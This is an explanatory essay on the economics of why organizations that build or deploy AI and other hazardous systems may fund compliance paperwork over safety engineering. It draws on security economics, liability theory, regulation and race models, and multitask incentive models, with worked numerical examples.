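# Why organizations underinvest in safety engineering relative to compliance paperwork

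## Compliance documents, safety engineering and the claim of underinvestment

Organizations that build or run hazardous systems spend money on both safety engineering and compliance artifacts. Safety engineering is technical work that lowers the chance or size of harm, such as monitoring, access control, fault correction and tests that can stop a release. Compliance artifacts are documents, certificates, attestations and published scores meant to show outsiders that the organization meets a requirement. The complaint that organizations buy too much of the paperwork and too little of the engineering is older than today's AI industry, but people now make it about AI developers (companies that train a model and supply it to others) and deployers (organizations that use an AI system in their own products or work). Much of the theory comes from an older field, the economics of information security.

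### A hospital buys a summarizing tool

A hospital might buy an AI tool that condenses the doctors' notes in a patient's record into a page for the next doctor on shift. The tool can leave out an allergy, invent a diagnosis, or expose the record to someone with no right to see it.

As compliance paperwork, the developer can write a model card, a short description of the model's intended uses, training data and test results. The hospital can keep a risk register, which lists foreseen hazards and the person responsible for each, and write an impact assessment of how the tool might affect patients. Either can also pay an outsider to vouch for it.

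SOC 2 is an auditing framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A licensed accountant examines a supplier's controls and writes a report, which the supplier shares with customers. arc42's *SOC 2* points out that there is no SOC 2 certificate, although people speak of one. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a table submitted to the US Department of Labor, the fuller "type 2" report gives the accountant's opinion on whether the supplier described its system properly, and whether the controls in that description were suitably designed and worked throughout a stated period. The supplier partly sets its own standard, because the controls must give reasonable assurance that it kept its own service commitments, judged against criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.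 A report confined to security and confidentiality would not cover whether the summaries are right. The report's reliability also depends on the accountant's diligence, and the AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* page says the institute is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor that offers SOC services.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, does lead to a certificate. It sets requirements for an organization's AI management system, meaning its policies, objectives and processes for handling AI. ISO (2023), which publishes the standard, describes it as a way to manage risk across an organization "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". According to IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, the organization must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities and have a process for assessing how its systems could affect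 individuals and society, including through foreseeable misuse. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the competence and consistency of the certifying bodies (ISO, 2025). So if the developer holds the certificate, an auditor has found that it has a process for managing AI, but nobody had to check any summaries.

A second gap concerns whose risk the standard addresses. The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), a brief from the European Commission's in-house research centre, observes that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organizations using AI, whereas the European Union's AI Act concerns the health, safety and rights of individuals. The brief finds some useful clauses in ISO/IEC 42001 but judges it "not aligned in objectives and approach" with the Act. Newer products may also focus on risk to organizations. Bramwell (2026), in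 *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported that the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company had launched a certification for AI systems and agents, which they present as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk. A hospital considering this certification would want to know how much business risk overlaps with risk to patients.

Safety engineering, unlike the paperwork, gives a visitor very little to look at. The developer can try out new versions on an isolated test system, where a fault cannot reach live records. The hospital can restrict which staff and which software may open which records. Its clinicians can compare a sample of summaries with the underlying notes before launch (clinical validation) and every month afterwards (monitoring). Somebody also needs the authority to stop a release or switch the tool off when the comparison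 goes badly. Stopping costs money as well, because it delays work that the hospital has planned around.

A lot of spending serves both compliance and safety engineering. A model evaluation produces a score that the developer can publish, and it may also uncover a fault that the developer then fixes. Inspectors can use an incident log as a record, and engineers can use it to guide repairs. Writing a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, can make engineers more rigorous, or it can merely justify a decision that management has already made. The JRC brief similarly treats logging as both engineering and documentation. It calls for standards that specify how a provider chooses which events to log, and how it implements, tests and documents the logging. It also calls for tests of whether human oversight measures actually prevent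 or reduce risk, which goes well beyond a written statement that a human is in charge.

One workable way to separate safety engineering from compliance paperwork is to ask whether the activity would still reduce harm if no outsider ever saw the document. An evaluation that can block a release passes this test, but the same evaluation fails if it is run for the sales brochure after the launch date is fixed, even though the two reports might be identical. The split between paperwork and engineering is therefore hard to measure from a budget, and harder still from the documents.

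### What "too little" could mean

The complaint runs together three claims, and the evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another:

- Firms spend less on safety engineering than would be best for society.
- Firms spend less on it than would be best for the firms themselves.
- Firms would spend more on it if buyers and regulators rewarded paperwork less.

Some invented figures show how these claims differ. Suppose monthly checks of the summaries cost the hospital $200,000 a year and prevent errors that would have cost the hospital $150,000 and its patients $300,000. Without the checks, the hospital is $50,000 better off and society as a whole is $250,000 worse off, so the hospital underinvests by society's standard but not by its own. If the hospital's own share of the loss were $250,000, skipping the checks would be a mistake by its own standard too. Neither result depends on paperwork.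 The claim about paperwork holds only if the hospital would start buying the checks once, say, its insurer stopped asking for certificates, but it might spend the savings on a new scanner instead.

Accidents alone are weak evidence that organizations spend less on safety than society would want. In the white paper *Are Firms and Consumers Investing Enough in Data Security?*, RAND Corporation researcher Sasha Romanosky argues that the right number of data breaches is above zero, because at some point another dollar of precaution prevents less than a dollar of harm. A complete absence of breaches would suggest that firms were spending too much. Romanosky saw little effort to test whether firms already take appropriate care, and offered some reason to think they might. Losses from cyber incidents came to less than 1% of firms' revenue, and in one survey only 13% of breach victims had suffered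 a financial loss.

By contrast, Moore (2024), in *Security Economics*, a guide for the UK's Cyber Security Body of Knowledge, considers underinvestment unsurprising when much of the harm falls on others. When the credit bureau Equifax exposed the credit reports of 143 million people in 2017, much of the harm fell on those people, on other financial institutions and on the US government, because employees with security clearances were among those exposed. Moore and Romanosky disagree less than they seem to, since Moore explains why a firm would ignore part of the harm, while Romanosky wants someone to measure that part before policy assumes it is large. Romanosky's figures also concern data breaches and would apply poorly to a tool that can contribute to a wrong dose. Strong evidence for the claim of underinvestment would identify a particular precaution with a known cost and a measured reduction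 in harm to everyone affected, and show that firms still do not buy it.

Showing that firms invest less than their own interest warrants requires different evidence, either of ignorance or of a conflict inside the firm. Both are plausible. Moore notes that companies prefer to hide attacks and their costs, which leaves other companies unable to estimate their own risk. Managers may also put their own interests first. Ross Anderson observes that they often buy products they know to be inferior from big-name suppliers, because the choice protects them from dismissal if things go wrong. A useful sign of underinvestment would be firms that spend more after receiving information, with no change in penalties. If spending changes only when liability does, the firms were probably already serving their own interest. Gordon and Loeb's is the best known of the formal models for estimating the firm's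 own optimum. A firm that invests less than that optimum is usually below society's as well, since outsiders normally gain from its precautions. The exceptions are precautions that shift the harm onto somebody else.

The claim about paperwork is the hardest of the three to support, because it concerns what firms would have done otherwise. Comparing what a firm spends on paperwork with what it spends on engineering can't show this. The evidence has to compare similar firms, or the same firms over time, under heavier and lighter demand for documents. If engineering work rises when the demand for documents falls, the two are substitutes, meaning that doing more of one makes the other harder to do, perhaps because the same few engineers do both. They may just as well be complements, meaning that doing one makes the other easier. A risk assessment sometimes reveals a hazard that someone then fixes,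 and in that case cutting paperwork would reduce safety too. Moore mentions that a rule could also do harm in a way that has little to do with engineers' time. If it sets a lax minimum standard, firms that would have done more may stop at the minimum.

### Who guards the system and who bears the loss

Security economics offers several reasons to expect organizations to underinvest in safety. In 2001 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical weaknesses do. He expected trouble when the party that could protect a system is not the one that suffers when it fails.

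The opening example was cash-machine fraud. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and the banks there grew careless until epidemics of fraud forced them to take more care. American banks suffered much less fraud, even though they spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. The comparison covers only a few countries, and their banks may have differed in other respects, though Moore holds that the technical side of bank security varies little between countries. If the example is sound, the size of a security budget is an incomplete measure of underinvestment. An organization can spend heavily on security and still have a poor record, because results also depend on what the money buys and who bears the losses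 when security fails.

Moore dates the discipline from this paper. In *Security Economics*, a later personal account, Anderson wrote that the story was more complex. He described working with the economist Hal Varian at Berkeley around the time of the first workshop on the subject, in June 2002.

Anderson's explanation relies on externalities, which are harms that a firm's choices cause to others and that the firm does not pay for. The 2001 paper gives Varian's example of a computer owner who may happily pay $100 for software that protects the machine but is unlikely to pay even $1 for software that stops intruders from using it to attack Amazon. The $300,000 of harm to patients in the hospital example is the same kind of externality.

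Information asymmetry is a different problem, in which the seller or regulated firm knows more about its own safety than buyers and regulators do. It can arise even when every loss falls on the buyer. The developer may know how often its tool drops a line from a record, while the hospital has only seen a demonstration. Moore writes that buyers in software markets cannot check claims of security, so they refuse to pay extra for security and choose by price and user interface. As a result, developers put their effort where buyers can see it.

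*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof 1970) provides the economic theory behind this, using the example of used cars. In its model, the quality *x* of the cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at *x* and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so both could gain from any sale. Buyers, however, see only the price *p*. At any price up to 2, owners sell only cars they value at *p* or less, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. A car of that quality is worth 0.75*p* to a buyer, which is less than the price. Lowering the price does not help, because the better cars on offer then leave the market too. Above 2, all the cars are for sale, but an average one is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. As a result, no cars are sold. If both sides could see quality and buyers had enough money, trading *N* cars would create a gain of *N*/2. If the quality that buyers cannot see is safety, the model gives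 a reason why careful suppliers may earn nothing for their care.

Real markets rarely vanish like this, and Akerlof listed institutions that keep them going. Guarantees put the risk on the seller. Brand names let disappointed buyers retaliate by shopping elsewhere, though this threat is weaker under lock-in, when changing supplier is expensive. Licences and diplomas certify a level of skill. Compliance documents are similar to licences in that they may give buyers useful information, but unlike guarantees, they don't shift the loss to the seller.

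How much security certificates tell buyers depends partly on who pays the examiner. Under the Orange Book, an American scheme for evaluating secure computers, the government evaluated the products it relied on. Anderson criticized the later European scheme and its international successor, the Common Criteria, for having vendors pay, which encouraged them to shop for the most lenient evaluator. Anderson's evidence came from about half a dozen disputed cases in which Anderson had been involved, and one would expect bad evaluations to be more common in disputed cases. Anderson also worried that a certificate might make a court less willing to order the vendor to open its files, leaving an injured customer worse off than if the product had never been certified.

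Moral hazard is the temptation to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss and cannot observe that care. A fully insured driver, for example, may drive more recklessly. Moore finds moral hazard on both sides in cloud computing, where customers cannot observe the provider's security efforts and the provider cannot always observe theirs, so each may leave the work to the other. The hospital and its developer have much the same relationship. A certificate could make the problem worse if the hospital treats it as a reason to skip its own checks.

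Sociologists have an account of empty paperwork that, unlike all of these ideas, doesn't assume somebody who calculates. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organizations adopt the offices, programs and procedures that society regards as proper because doing so brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not the procedures work. Since the official procedures often fit the actual work badly, organizations let the two diverge, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. One of their examples was hospitals, which "treat, not cure, patients" and try to ignore information on cure rates. Close inspection would reveal the gap, so organizations keep inspection ceremonial, and accreditors and boards of trustees go along with it.

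Meyer and Rowan describe staff who act in good faith and make things work informally behind the official structure, so their argument is not an accusation of fraud. They declined to say whether the arrangement does harm overall, and they illustrated their theory without measuring how often decoupling happens. For the hospital, the theory suggests that a risk register may go unread without anyone having chosen to ignore it. If so, a bigger fine for missing registers would only produce more registers.

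### What each kind of evidence can show

Nobody can observe security directly. Moore explains that researchers infer it from indicators such as open network ports or the controls a firm has adopted, and that simple comparisons mislead because firms that spend more on security often suffer more attacks. Valuable targets attract attackers and also have more to protect, and the timing of the spending matters too. One study that accounted for timing and industry found that firms with more countermeasures had fewer incidents. Evidence about paperwork has the same problem, and each method solves only part of it.

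| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Formal models | Whether a proposed cause could produce too little safety, for instance when one worker has a visible task and a hidden one | Whether it does so in any actual firm |
| Spending data | How much goes to each side, where accounts separate them | Whether the amount is too small or well spent |
| Records of disclosure rules, audits and insurance | What firms publish and what outsiders ask of them | What firms do where nobody looks |
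| Tests of certificates and scores | Whether holders have better safety records than others | Whether the certificate made them safer, or safer firms sought it |
| Accident inquiries | How documents and practice came apart in one organization | How common this is, since inquiries seldom study places where nothing went wrong |
| Interviews and surveys | How staff see the trade-off and where their time goes | The size of the effect, or whether staff blame the right cause |
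| Field experiments | What a change in audits or fines does, because chance decides who gets it | Whether the result holds in another industry |
| Studies of rule changes | What happened across many firms over several years | Whether something else changed at the same time |

Field experiments and studies of rule changes are the strongest evidence on whether paperwork displaces engineering, but even they can mislead if they measure outcomes through documents such as incident reports. Reported incidents may fall after a new rule because fewer incidents happen or because people report fewer of them.

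## Economic models of how much safety a firm buys

In most of the models below, profit-seeking alone leads a firm to spend too little on safety. Nearly all of them leave out certificates, model cards and auditors, so they are much more relevant to the claim that firms underinvest than to the claim that paperwork is to blame.

### The last dollar of precaution

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect one set of information, such as a customer list. The vulnerability *v* is the probability that an attack would succeed without added protection. The potential loss *L* is the damage a successful attack would do to the firm, multiplied by the probability that somebody attacks. Without added protection, the firm's expected loss is *vL*. If the firm spends *z* on protection, the probability that an attack succeeds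 falls from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*).

Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar lowers this probability, though by less than the dollar before it, and that no finite sum lowers it to zero. To maximize its net benefit, [*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)]*L* − *z*, the firm should keep spending until −(∂*S*/∂*z*)*L* = 1. At that point the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, and any further dollar would save less.

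Under the rule, as in Romanosky's account, some breaches are not worth preventing. In the article's introduction, Gordon and Loeb cite a survey in which 91% of respondents had detected breaches within a year, and take it as a sign that many firms invest too little. The rule weakens that inference, because some of those breaches may not have been worth preventing.

To get a number from the model, they had to choose specific functions for *S*. In one family *S* = *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β, and in the other *S* = *v*^(α*z* + 1), where α and β measure how much protection a dollar buys. For both families the best spending is always below *vL*/*e*, or about 37% of the expected loss, and it is often well below that. In the first family with β = 1, for instance, it never exceeds 25%. A firm that spends 10% of its expected loss on security may therefore be spending the right amount.

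In the second family, the best spending first rises with vulnerability and then falls back to zero, because very exposed information costs too much to protect. With α = 0.00001 and *L* = $400,000, spending pays only when *v* is between about 0.1 and 0.7. So a firm that spends nothing to protect its most exposed system may be acting in its own financial interest, although people outside the firm may still suffer from the choice.

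Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% ceiling held for every function that met their conditions. Willemson showed that it does not in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*. The main example is *S* = *v*(1 − *z*/*b*)^*k*, where *b* is the price of complete security. Optimal spending can reach 44% of the expected loss when *k* is 3, and it approaches 50% as *k* falls toward 2. This curve reaches zero, which the original conditions forbid, but Willemson could reshape its tail to satisfy them without changing the optimal spending. If the original requirement that the curve's second derivative be continuous is dropped, optimal spending can come close to 100% of the expected loss. Kjell Hausken had already found counterexamples, but by changing more of the original conditions.

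According to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later paper on the model, the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the ceiling to many other functions. It holds whenever each extra dollar removes no larger a *proportion* of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. To prove this, let *r* be the proportion removed per dollar at the best level of spending *z*. Earlier dollars removed at least that proportion, so the remaining expected loss is at most *vL* × *e*^(−*rz*). Since the last dollar saves exactly a dollar, *r* times the remaining expected loss equals 1. Therefore *z*/(*vL*) is at most *rz* × *e*^(−*rz*), which never exceeds 1/*e*.

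Willemson's curve violates the condition from the first dollar, because each dollar removes a larger proportion of the remaining risk than the one before. A system with a short list of faults could behave the same way. Each repair may remove a little less risk than the one before, yet a larger proportion of what is left, until the last repair removes all of it. Nobody knows in advance which kind of curve describes a given piece of safety engineering. Willemson saw no reason to think that any function in the two original families describes a real case, and Gordon and Loeb admit that there is no simple procedure for estimating the probabilities. The 37% figure is therefore a poor basis for judging a safety budget. The rule about the last dollar is much more robust, and the rest of this section relies on it.

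### When somebody else bears the loss

Under this rule, a firm weighs only its own losses, so it spends less on safety when part of the harm falls on others. Suppose that *S* = *v*/(*z* + 1), where *z* is safety spending in millions of dollars, and that the total expected loss is $10 million if the firm spends nothing. A firm that bears the whole loss minimizes *z* + 10/(*z* + 1). The last dollar spent reduces the expected loss by a dollar when (*z* + 1)² = 10, so the firm spends √10 − 1, or about $2.16 million. A firm that bears only a fifth of the loss has an initial expected loss of $2 million and spends √2 − 1, or about $0.41 million.

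| Share of the loss the firm bears | What it spends | Expected loss that remains, to everyone | Spending plus remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.16 | 3.16 | 5.32 |
| Half | 1.24 | 4.47 | 5.71 |
| A fifth | 0.41 | 7.07 | 7.49 |
| A tenth | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The firm that bears a fifth of the loss is well informed and makes no mistake by spending so little. Raising its spending to $2.16 million would leave it about $1 million worse off, although society as a whole, including the firm, would be about $2.2 million better off. Letting the firm off half the loss costs society less than $0.4 million, but letting it off nine-tenths costs nearly $4.7 million, because the firm then buys no protection. The example includes no paperwork, so cutting paperwork could not reduce the underinvestment it shows.

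*Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada paper last updated in 2024, adds information asymmetry to the externality. Security spending protects both a firm and its clients, but clients can't see how much the firm spends, and firms spend too little. In the model, a regulator can set a minimum level of spending, or the law can shift losses from clients to firms. Either remedy brings spending to the best level possible given the hidden information.

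Making a firm liable for losses works only if the firm can pay. Shavell (1986) pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a party with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Shavell's larger example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million considering whether to build a nuclear plant whose failure could cost billions. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on safety.

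Suppose the $10 million expected loss in the earlier example comes from a 1% chance of a $1 billion accident, and the firm has only $200 million. The law makes it liable for all the damage, but it can lose only a fifth of that amount, so it spends about $0.41 million on safety, the same as if it were legally liable for only a fifth. One bad accident could wipe out a small deployer's assets, but the largest developers have much more to lose. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at multi-trillion-dollar valuations, which would make bankruptcy relevant mainly to catastrophes. Gordon and Loeb excluded losses on that scale from their model because they doubted that a firm would treat a ruinous loss as just a larger version of an ordinary one.

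Shavell found that liability insurance often doesn't close the gap. If the party with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses it would never have had to bear, so buying little or no cover can be sensible. For those who do buy cover, the effect on safety depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer can easily check that a safety device is in place and adjust the premium, but it may have no good way to tell how well the utility trains its operators. In that case, insurance weakens the utility's motive to train them.

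Shavell also compared strict liability, under which a firm pays whenever it causes harm, with negligence, under which it pays only if it took too little care. Negligence did better in the model because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. But Shavell treated care as effort. When care costs money, as most safety engineering does, *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reports the opposite ranking, so the case for negligence as a remedy when firms can't pay for all the harm they cause is weak.

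### Splitting the work between developer and deployer

In the hospital example, both the developer that trains the model and the hospital that tests and adapts it can make the summarizing tool safer. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modeled this arrangement in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* and found that a safety rule aimed only at deployers, such as the hospital, can make the final product less safe.

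In their game, the regulator first announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the deployer or both. The firms then agree on how to divide the revenue. Next, the developer builds in some safety, and the deployer either adds more or walks away. If the deployer walks away, neither firm earns anything. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final safety level, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Assume also that the firms split the revenue equally.

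1. Without a rule, each firm gets half a unit of revenue for each unit of safety. Each finds it worthwhile to add 0.25 and no more. Final safety is 0.5, and each firm earns 0.1875.
2. The regulator now requires deployers to reach 0.49. This looks harmless, since the product already exceeds it.
3. The developer considers adding nothing. Before the rule this would have been a mistake, because the deployer would still have added only 0.25, and the developer would have earned just 0.125. Under the rule the deployer has to supply the whole 0.49. That costs it 0.2401 and brings in 0.245, so it makes a sliver of profit and stays in the market.
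4. The developer earns 0.245 without spending anything, which beats 0.1875. It therefore adds nothing, and final safety drops to 0.49.

The fall in safety is tiny in this example, but on the same assumptions a minimum of 0.38 would also lead the developer to add nothing, and safety would fall by about a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 would change nothing, because the developer would rather keep doing its share. A minimum of 0.5 or more can't reduce safety, since compliance alone keeps it at least as high as before.

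Laufer and colleagues proved that, with costs of this form, some minimum on the deployer alone will backfire whenever both firms get a share of the revenue. The effect grows with the developer's share. They also ran a version with one developer and three deployers, in which firms choose both performance and safety. A rule on the deployers alone lowered safety in two of the three products.

Rules on both firms can do much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the deployer must bring the product to 1, safety doubles, and with an equal split each firm earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. The firms couldn't achieve this with a promise, because the deployer moves last and, once the developer has put in its 0.5, does best by adding only 0.25. A binding rule prevents this, so both firms have a selfish reason to ask for one.

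All of this assumes that the regulator can measure safety itself and punish any shortfall. A regulator that checks documents instead may get proxy compliance, where a firm meets the visible requirement exactly but reduces harm by less than is best for society.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modeled a similar supply chain and found no backfiring. One developer serves several competing deployers, and only the deployers face fines or reputational damage from accidents. The developer still has a reason to spend on safety, because it chooses its safety work before negotiating its access fees. A safer model saves the deployers money, and the developer can claim part of the saving as a higher fee.

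The developer can't capture all the savings that a safer model brings its customers. Suppose a safer version of the summarizing tool would save each of ten hospitals $1 million, and the developer has enough bargaining power to capture half. It would then pay up to $5 million for improvements worth $10 million to the hospitals. The hospitals would gain by pooling their money to fund more, but each one negotiates only for itself. Tsoy found that the developer invests more under a flat subscription than under a charge per use, because a charge per use discourages deployers from using the model.

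Competition among deployers generally pushes their own safety spending above the level that would maximize the industry's combined profit. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take business from its rivals, and it ignores their losses when deciding how much to spend. If there are enough deployers and their products are similar enough, they also spend more than the level that maximizes Tsoy's measure of market welfare, which adds consumers' benefits from the product to the firms' profits. That measure leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers, so this spending is not necessarily too high for society.

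However, when there are only a few deployers, adding another can lower the combined safety work of developer and deployers, because competition shrinks each deployer's business and therefore the money that a safer model would save. Once there are many, adding another raises the total, because the developer's work improves every deployer's product and the developer can collect from all of them.

Tsoy attributes the disagreement over backfiring to the stylized costs in Laufer and colleagues' game and to its lack of explicit competition and bargaining. The order of events seems at least as important. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the firms divide the revenue before the developer does its work, so a developer that adds nothing still collects its share. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate later, and a deployer left with a large compliance bill has less to pay the developer. A hospital that signs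 a long fixed-price contract looks more like the first case, while one that tests each new version before renewing looks more like the second.

The fee mechanism also works only if the hospital can tell how safe the tool is and can credibly threaten to stop using it. Tsoy's deployers can judge safety and can always go back to working without the model. If they couldn't judge safety, the fee would not track it, and lock-in would weaken their threat to leave. Tsoy's other assumptions are also fairly favorable to the market. The deployers are all alike, extra safety work never makes the model less useful, and enforcement is perfect. Under these conditions, a minimum safety standard for either the developer or the deployers never lowers total safety, though a very strict one may drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy's analysis also covers only ordinary errors, such as toxic output or unqualified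 advice, not catastrophes.

### Racing developers

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt everyone, including the firms that lost the race.

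In the race model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending toward speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous when it does. In Tsoy's model, competition mostly raised deployers' spending on safety. The two results are compatible because the firms face different incentives. Tsoy's deployers lose money when their own products fail and gain customers when those products fail less often, whereas the racing firms win a prize for arriving first, and a slower, safer firm may get nothing.

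Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of disaster depends on the size of the market. More resources can lower the risk below a critical market size, where firms expect to gain from reaching AGI, but they raise it in larger markets. In an account of the paper from the University of Chicago's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda suggests that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they have room for both safety and new capabilities. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in a market with few firms, because it might reduce their safety work as well as slow them down.

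Above the critical size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a disaster whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This also gives firms a reason to welcome common rules, since a firm that slows down alone risks losing the race, while a rule that slows everyone reduces the pressure to cut safety. Even without a regulator, a firm that could convincingly commit to moving more cautiously would lead its rivals to slow down too, but it is difficult to make such a commitment convincing.

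Here, as in Laufer and colleagues' game, firms may want regulation for selfish reasons. A company's call for rules is therefore poor evidence about its motives, and it doesn't show that the company already spends as much on safety as it would under those rules.

How far the Chicago results apply to actual developers depends partly on how the race works. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes another recent model, by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms advance under a shared risk of disaster. The firms can keep racing forever when the risk is low, but not when it is high. The Chicago firms race even when they expect to lose by it, and this difference suggests that the number of competitors and the details of the hazard matter a good deal. Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms have more trouble holding back when they can hide their capabilities from each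 other.

The assumption that being first is worth a great deal is plausible. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and argues that developers will have to outpace competitors to profit from this spending. This is evidence of strong commercial pressure, but it doesn't show that the winner would take nearly everything. Mills notes that developers also have to stop customers from moving to cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

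A more doubtful assumption is that every dollar spent on safety comes at the expense of speed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety investments are hard to separate from improvements in product quality. For example, a developer selling a summarizing tool to hospitals has a commercial reason to reduce invented diagnoses. Fierce competition should therefore lead firms to do considerable work on preventing many kinds of accident. The paper predicts neglect mainly in research on rare catastrophes, where customers notice no difference before a catastrophe happens. It cites a growing number of stories about leading developers rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. These stories fit the argument, but they don't establish how much testing would have been enough.

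### Whether a developer has one safety budget

In every model so far, a firm picks an amount of safety and gets the most protection the money can buy. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* examines when this reasonably describes an AI developer. In the simple picture, the developer will give up only so much usefulness for safety, and it chooses the measures that reduce risk most for the usefulness lost. Someone who wants more safety can either invent measures that sacrifice less usefulness or persuade the developer to give up more.

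The model applies to a developer that is concerned about risk but has to hurry, perhaps because a reckless competitor is close behind. It also applies to some developers that care much less about risk. For example, if valuable employees threaten to quit, management may agree to changes up to a certain cost and let the employees choose which ones. Employees who understand the risks will then pick the measures that reduce them most for that cost.

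The simple bargain model fails when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities. A developer that wants to calm its staff will choose whatever does so at the lowest cost. Outside assessors have to focus on points they can justify to their own audience, and lawmakers have to choose measures in advance that somebody can later verify. In each case the developer has reason to satisfy the people applying the pressure, and may choose measures with little regard for their effect on risk. Redwood Research considers these cases plausibly more important than the simple bargain. The essay's argument is based on experience in the field, and it has no data on how often each case occurs.

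If Redwood Research is right, safety spending can't be reduced to a single quantity like *z* in the Gordon–Loeb model. Two developers could spend the same amount and face very different levels of risk, and a developer under growing outside pressure could spend more without reducing risk much. The externality argument would still hold, because a firm that escapes most of the loss has little reason to prevent it. But a larger safety budget would not necessarily mean a safer system.

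*Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) extends the Gordon–Loeb model to give the firm a reason to care what outsiders see. It studies a scheme in which Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) plans to give companies three, four or five stars for cybersecurity. Three stars require experts to confirm the company's own declaration, and four require certification by a third party. In the model, spending still reduces breaches smoothly, but a company gains customers and deters attackers only when it crosses the threshold for another star.

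Companies seek the three-star rating, the lowest grade, to avoid losing customers as the scheme spreads, and they seek a fourth star only if it would bring in enough new business. In Kanai and Matsuura's simulations, generous subsidies for the three-star rating could weaken the incentive to move up, leaving companies at that grade. They call this the "checkbox compliance trap". The trap is a possible outcome of a scheme that the ministry was still designing. Companies caught in it would still have spent more on security than they did before being rated.

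## Economic models of why visible work is funded first

A company that stops at three stars in the Japanese rating scheme is paying for what its customers can see. Much of the economic theory that helps explain this behavior comes from studies of how employers choose and pay workers.

### When only one task can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking and drill the basic skills on the test. One teacher in South Carolina even gave students the answers to a statewide test to earn a better performance rating. A factory that pays by the piece has a similar problem if it can count the output but can't easily judge its quality.

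In both cases the reward makes people work harder and also directs their attention. When an employer can measure only one of two tasks, a bigger reward for that task may draw effort away from the other.

The same reasoning can apply to a developer whose customers see its certificates but not its engineering. As an illustration, let *p* be the amount of paperwork the developer does and *e* the amount of safety engineering. Each unit of paperwork brings in *w*ₚ from customers, and each unit of engineering saves the developer *w*ₑ in losses of its own. Doing both costs

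(*p*² + *e*²)/2 + *kpe*,

where *k* lies between −1 and 1. A positive *k* makes the two tasks substitutes, and a negative *k* makes them complements.

The developer does more of each task until the cost of the last unit equals its reward, so *p* + *ke* = *w*ₚ and *e* + *kp* = *w*ₑ. Solving these gives *e* = (*w*ₑ − *kw*ₚ)/(1 − *k*²). In the table, *w*ₑ stays at 1 while the reward for paperwork, *w*ₚ, rises from 1 to 1.8.

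| How the tasks interact | Paperwork, before and after | Engineering, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (*k* = 0.5) | 0.67 → 1.73 | 0.67 → 0.13 |
| Unrelated (*k* = 0) | 1.00 → 1.80 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Complements (*k* = −0.5) | 2.00 → 3.07 | 2.00 → 2.53 |

So whether paperwork crowds out engineering depends on the sign of *k*, which theory can't determine. The sign probably varies by document. A customer's security questionnaire may take engineers' time without giving them anything useful, while a good incident log saves them time when the next fault appears. The sign may also change over time, because a firm with a fixed number of engineers this year can hire compliance staff next year.

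When the tasks are substitutes, the budget can be a very misleading measure of safety engineering. In the first row, the developer's combined spending on safety and compliance more than doubles, from 0.67 to 1.63, while its engineering falls by four-fifths.

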